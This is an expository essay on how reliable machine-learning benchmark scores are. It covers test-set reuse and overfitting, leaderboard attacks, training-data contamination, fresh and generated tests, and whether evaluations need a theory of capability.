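By 2019, researchers had been testing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photos for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both datasets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, down to the instructions for the people who checked the labels. Every model they tested did worse on the new photos than on the original ones.

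| Model | Accuracy on original photos | Accuracy on new photos |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, older method using random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best model on the original photos | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Recht and colleagues concluded that the 11-point drop came from the new photos being slightly harder, rather than mainly from the overfitting that theorists had warned about. If developers had mainly been fitting the old test photos, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most chances to learn from earlier scores, but these models lost less than the old ones. The best ImageNet model's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points on the old photos to 28.2 on the new ones, and the order of the models hardly changed.

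Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the new ImageNet test set's extra difficulty to how its photos were chosen. The replication had matched new photos to the originals by selection frequency, the share of people who agreed that a photo showed the labelled object. A few people's answers give only a noisy estimate of this share, and choosing photos by a noisy estimate can make the new set less recognisable than the old one. After correcting for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

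Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison, because it usually splits each test set at random into public and private parts. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests. The most popular contest scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test examples. With that many submissions, the random-list attack would raise the score on a yes/no test of that size from 50% to about 58%. In the actual contest, public and private scores were nearly the same, even among the top 10% of submissions.

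Roelofs and colleagues found unusually large gaps in five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy. Three had very small test sets, one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, and one hadn't split its data randomly. In many contests, statistical tests found more small gaps than chance would explain, so some overfitting probably occurred, but its effect was usually below 1 percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

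### Why the worst case rarely occurs

The theorems about adaptivity are worst-case results, and ordinary developers don't behave like the contestant who submits random lists. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who react only when a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm.

Models also resemble one another. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of photos, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If one model's test score is close to its population accuracy, a similar model's score is very likely to be close too, so testing the second model adds little risk of a misleading score. For models chosen in advance, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 to be tested on 50,000 photos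 before any score is likely to be off by more than a percentage point. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also mention evidence that tests with many possible labels are harder to overfit, and think several such explanations work together.

Another explanation uses description length. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which studies AI agents that do machine-learning research, describes a proposal by Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang. They imagine explaining a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If the referee can rebuild the model from a few sentences, its design can't contain much information about the test set.

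More recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) studied a common temptation, choosing a model's training settings by its test score. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, they trained 36,000 models on five datasets. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, then compared the version that did best on validation data (held-out examples meant for making such choices) with the one that did best on the test. Choosing by test score inflated scores on every dataset, but the increase was usually smaller than the variation from other sources of chance. In many cases both methods picked the same version. When every model had the same advantage, the rankings hardly changed.

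It is still unfair to compare a model tuned on the test with one that wasn't. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which a single deliberately tuned model reached the top ranks of a set of leaderboards. Even properly separated validation data can mislead, although *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no sign of this in about 60% of the searches it analysed.

### Leaderboards with many winners

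Much of this reassurance comes from leaderboards with one score per model. Newer benchmarks often report separate scores for many tasks, and users can weight them as they like. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this weakens the Ladder's protection.

Suppose three models are tested on two tasks, and their error rates are 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The first model is best for someone who cares only about the first task, the second for someone who weights the tasks equally, and the third for someone who cares only about the second task. Each would set a record under some weighting, so the leaderboard would have to reveal something about all three. The number of models that can be best under some weighting grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

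Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k to handle k adaptive submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a large enough multiple of log k, the test set has to grow with √k. For 32,768 submissions, log₂ k is 15 and √k is about 181.

They then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of random routers, programs that send each question to one of two models, and used the feedback to build a final router by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed task scores for every router that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

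Most of these attacks used 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But their result means we can't assume that experience with Kaggle and ImageNet applies to benchmarks with ten scores per model.

### Test questions in the training data

Someone who sees only scores learns about a test a little at a time, but training on the questions gives a model all the answers at once. Its score is then no evidence of how well it would answer new questions. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include any published benchmark.

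*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which versions of BART, an old and small language model, were trained on public test questions. They scored between 85.6% and 92.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while the best model on a well-known leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. On a set of medical exam questions, even the smallest version scored 92.2%, against 86.3% for the leader. Like the lookup table in the addition example, these models had stored the answers. The result shows that a model can score high on a public test while having almost none of the ability being tested, though it isn't evidence that the leading developers cheat.

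To find out how much real models had benefited, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k in 2024, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. As the ImageNet replication showed, new questions can be unintentionally harder, so a drop by itself is weak evidence of memorising. The large differences in the drops between models are stronger evidence.

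Researchers have more recently tried to detect memorising without writing new questions. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) used 19 datasets to test eight open models that write or analyse code. They changed each question in up to five increasingly strong steps that a person would hardly notice, such as rewording the instructions or renaming variables. A model's sensitivity is its largest drop in performance from one step to the next. They expect a memorised answer to fail suddenly when the question changes a little, and a general skill to degrade slowly.

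One result supports the method. The model StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems included in its training data, and far lower sensitivity on other sets. But its training data also included CodeContest, another of the tested sets, which didn't stand out in the same way.

Djiré and colleagues were surprised to find low sensitivity on two datasets that many researchers suspect have leaked. On CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their repairs, sensitivity was below 0.1 for every model. They suggest that the models have developed a general understanding of common security flaws. Low sensitivity doesn't establish this, because a model that gave the same answer to every question would have a sensitivity of zero. They also mention that a model which has seen many copies of an example may tolerate small changes to it. High sensitivity is ambiguous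 too, since a model that has never seen a problem and barely understands it may also fail after a small change.

### Private, fresh and generated tests

The most direct remedy is to use questions that the model can't have seen. There are several ways of doing this, and they solve different problems:

| Kind of test | Does it prevent leaked answers? | Does it prevent overfitting through reuse? | Does it cover more cases? |
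|---|---|---|---|
| Private: the tester keeps the questions secret | Yes, while they stay secret | No, if developers keep seeing scores | No |
| Fresh: people write it after the model's training ends | Yes, for that model | Yes, the first time | Not by itself |
| Generated: a program produces new questions each time | Mostly, if there are enough possible questions | Yes | Only within what the program can produce |

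New test problems may soon end up in training data. LBPP, one of the sets that Djiré and colleagues used, has 161 Python problems written to be absent from training data when it was published in July 2024. Any later model may have trained on them. Dated versions of a test help because a tester can pick questions newer than the model.

Another advantage of generated tests is that the tester knows exactly which population the questions come from. If a program draws random pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, a model's average score estimates its accuracy over all such pairs. New questions also restore the independence that the guarantees need. But the test can still miss rare failures, so the faulty addition rule would usually pass it.

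One could instead keep adding questions that current models get wrong, so that the test gets harder as the models improve. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress on such dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The answer to an open problem can't be in the training data. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal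 version.

Neither memory nor luck can explain this success, and a proof checker leaves very little room for marking errors. The result therefore shows that a system of this kind can produce a new proof of a hard theorem. The training data surely included many relevant techniques, but mathematicians also learn such techniques during their education.

A paper reporting that a model solved a problem is weak evidence of the model's reliability. Estimating how often a model succeeds requires a list of problems and a record of every attempt, including the failures. A laboratory that tried one problem and solved it could publish the same paper as one that tried a thousand and solved only that one. People also choose which problems to try and which results to announce, so solved problems aren't a random sample from any task family. A laboratory could fix this by publishing its list of problems before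 starting and reporting every outcome.

The proof refutes the suggestion that the model can only repeat stored answers, which was the useful part of the usual argument. It also does not identify what the model has learned, because many different ways of searching for proofs could have led to the same counterexample.

### What evaluations report

To use a score as evidence, a reader needs to know which population the questions came from, how uncertain the score is, whether the model could have seen the questions, and which cases the test leaves out. The GPT-3 paper's addition test did well by this standard in 2020. A reader can calculate a margin of error of about 1.8 points for its score on three-digit sums.

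Many later benchmarks are harder to interpret. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, give the example of MMLU-Pro, which is meant to test general understanding and reasoning. A single question may require factual recall, language skill and several kinds of reasoning, so it isn't obvious what population of tasks the score describes.

For practical reasons, the data used to evaluate a model are often not independent of how the model was chosen. The organisers of GLUE, a set of language tasks, keep the test answers secret, so developers report results on a public development set. Fregonara and colleagues note that the developers of the language models BERT and RoBERTa also used this set to choose which version to report.

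Three of the 2026 papers on evaluation show how much the answers can vary even among researchers who study the problem:

| | Main claim | Population | Uncertainty | Independence from training | Range of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fregonara and colleagues | Tuning on the test raises scores slightly and rarely changes rankings | Random splits of five datasets | 30 paired runs per model, with 95% intervals | Built into the splits, though the language models had earlier training | Eight models per dataset, 30 settings per run |
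| Allouah and Duchi | An attacker can mislead a leaderboard | Saved results from four benchmarks | 250 trials | The attacker never sees the held-out part | One family of attacks |
| Djiré and colleagues | Some models rely on memorised code more than others | Questions from 19 public datasets | Significance tests | Mostly unknown, and the thing they try to measure | Eight open models, surface changes only |

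The claim about attacks needs only one convincing example, so its narrow range is not a problem. The claim about tuning is about averages, and random splits with 30 repetitions suit it well. The suggestion that code models have a general understanding of security flaws needs broader evidence. Renaming variables is not enough, because it tests only a small part of what such an understanding would include.

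### Whether evaluations need a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson argue that a score is never a direct measurement of capability, because anyone who interprets it has already assumed some theory of what capability is. Averaging a model's marks assumes classical test theory, in which an observed score φ is a true score θ plus a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The errors have to average out to zero and be unrelated to ability, and every question counts equally. Item response theory, which underlies many school tests, instead treats θ as a hidden ability and gives each question a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates:

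chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^−(aθ − b))

If a and θ are both 1, the chance of a correct answer is about 73% for a question of difficulty 0 and 12% for one of difficulty 3. A model that is right on half of a set of hard questions therefore has more ability than one that is right on half of an easy set. Other theories split capability into separate skills. To answer 3 + 4 − 1, for example, a candidate needs both addition and subtraction.

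Jo and Wilson tested seven open language models on eight tasks and interpreted the same answers under four theories. The rankings by accuracy and by hidden ability were mostly the same, but some conclusions about particular skills differed. Under one theory, poor social reasoning explained the models' bad results on a film recommendation task. When Jo and Wilson allowed a lack of world knowledge to explain the errors too, the estimates of social reasoning rose considerably, although the answers had not changed.

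They also argue that the errors of AI systems aren't random in the way these theories require. A model may do consistently worse with one style of wording, and benchmark writers usually word each question only once, in similar styles. Adding more questions in the same style makes the error bar smaller but doesn't remove the bias.

They propose an Evaluation Card, on which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they have averaged over, and whether other theories would give the same result. This would make many scores easier to interpret. However, the card has no heading for whether the model saw the questions in training, so evaluators could complete it carefully and still report a worthless score.

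*The Evaluation Trap* would reject any benchmark that a system could pass without the claimed mechanism. It also warns of a circle in which developers build whatever a benchmark rewards, until people come to define the capability by the benchmark. The warning seems reasonable, but no test based only on answers can meet the paper's standard for benchmarks when the claim is about mechanism. Evaluators would have to look inside the model, which is difficult, or make a more modest claim.

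There is a good case that evaluation practice has done well without the theory. Jo and Wilson themselves discuss the view that benchmarks are engineering tools, which developers need to be quick and standard rather than precise about what they measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes beating the best previous score as the "iron rule" by which the field judges new methods. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the whole method as a simple trick of training on one part of the data, ranking models on the other, and letting people compete. Even *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its expert authors were "deeply surprised" by how little harm the reuse of tests had done.

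The evidence supports this defence as far as rankings go. After almost ten years of heavy use, ImageNet scores mispredicted scores on the new photos by 11 points but still ranked the models in nearly the right order. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to pick the better of two models. Jo and Wilson reply that people usually also use the scores to make claims about progress, safety and general ability. A ranking can't support those claims, because it shows only which model did better on the questions.
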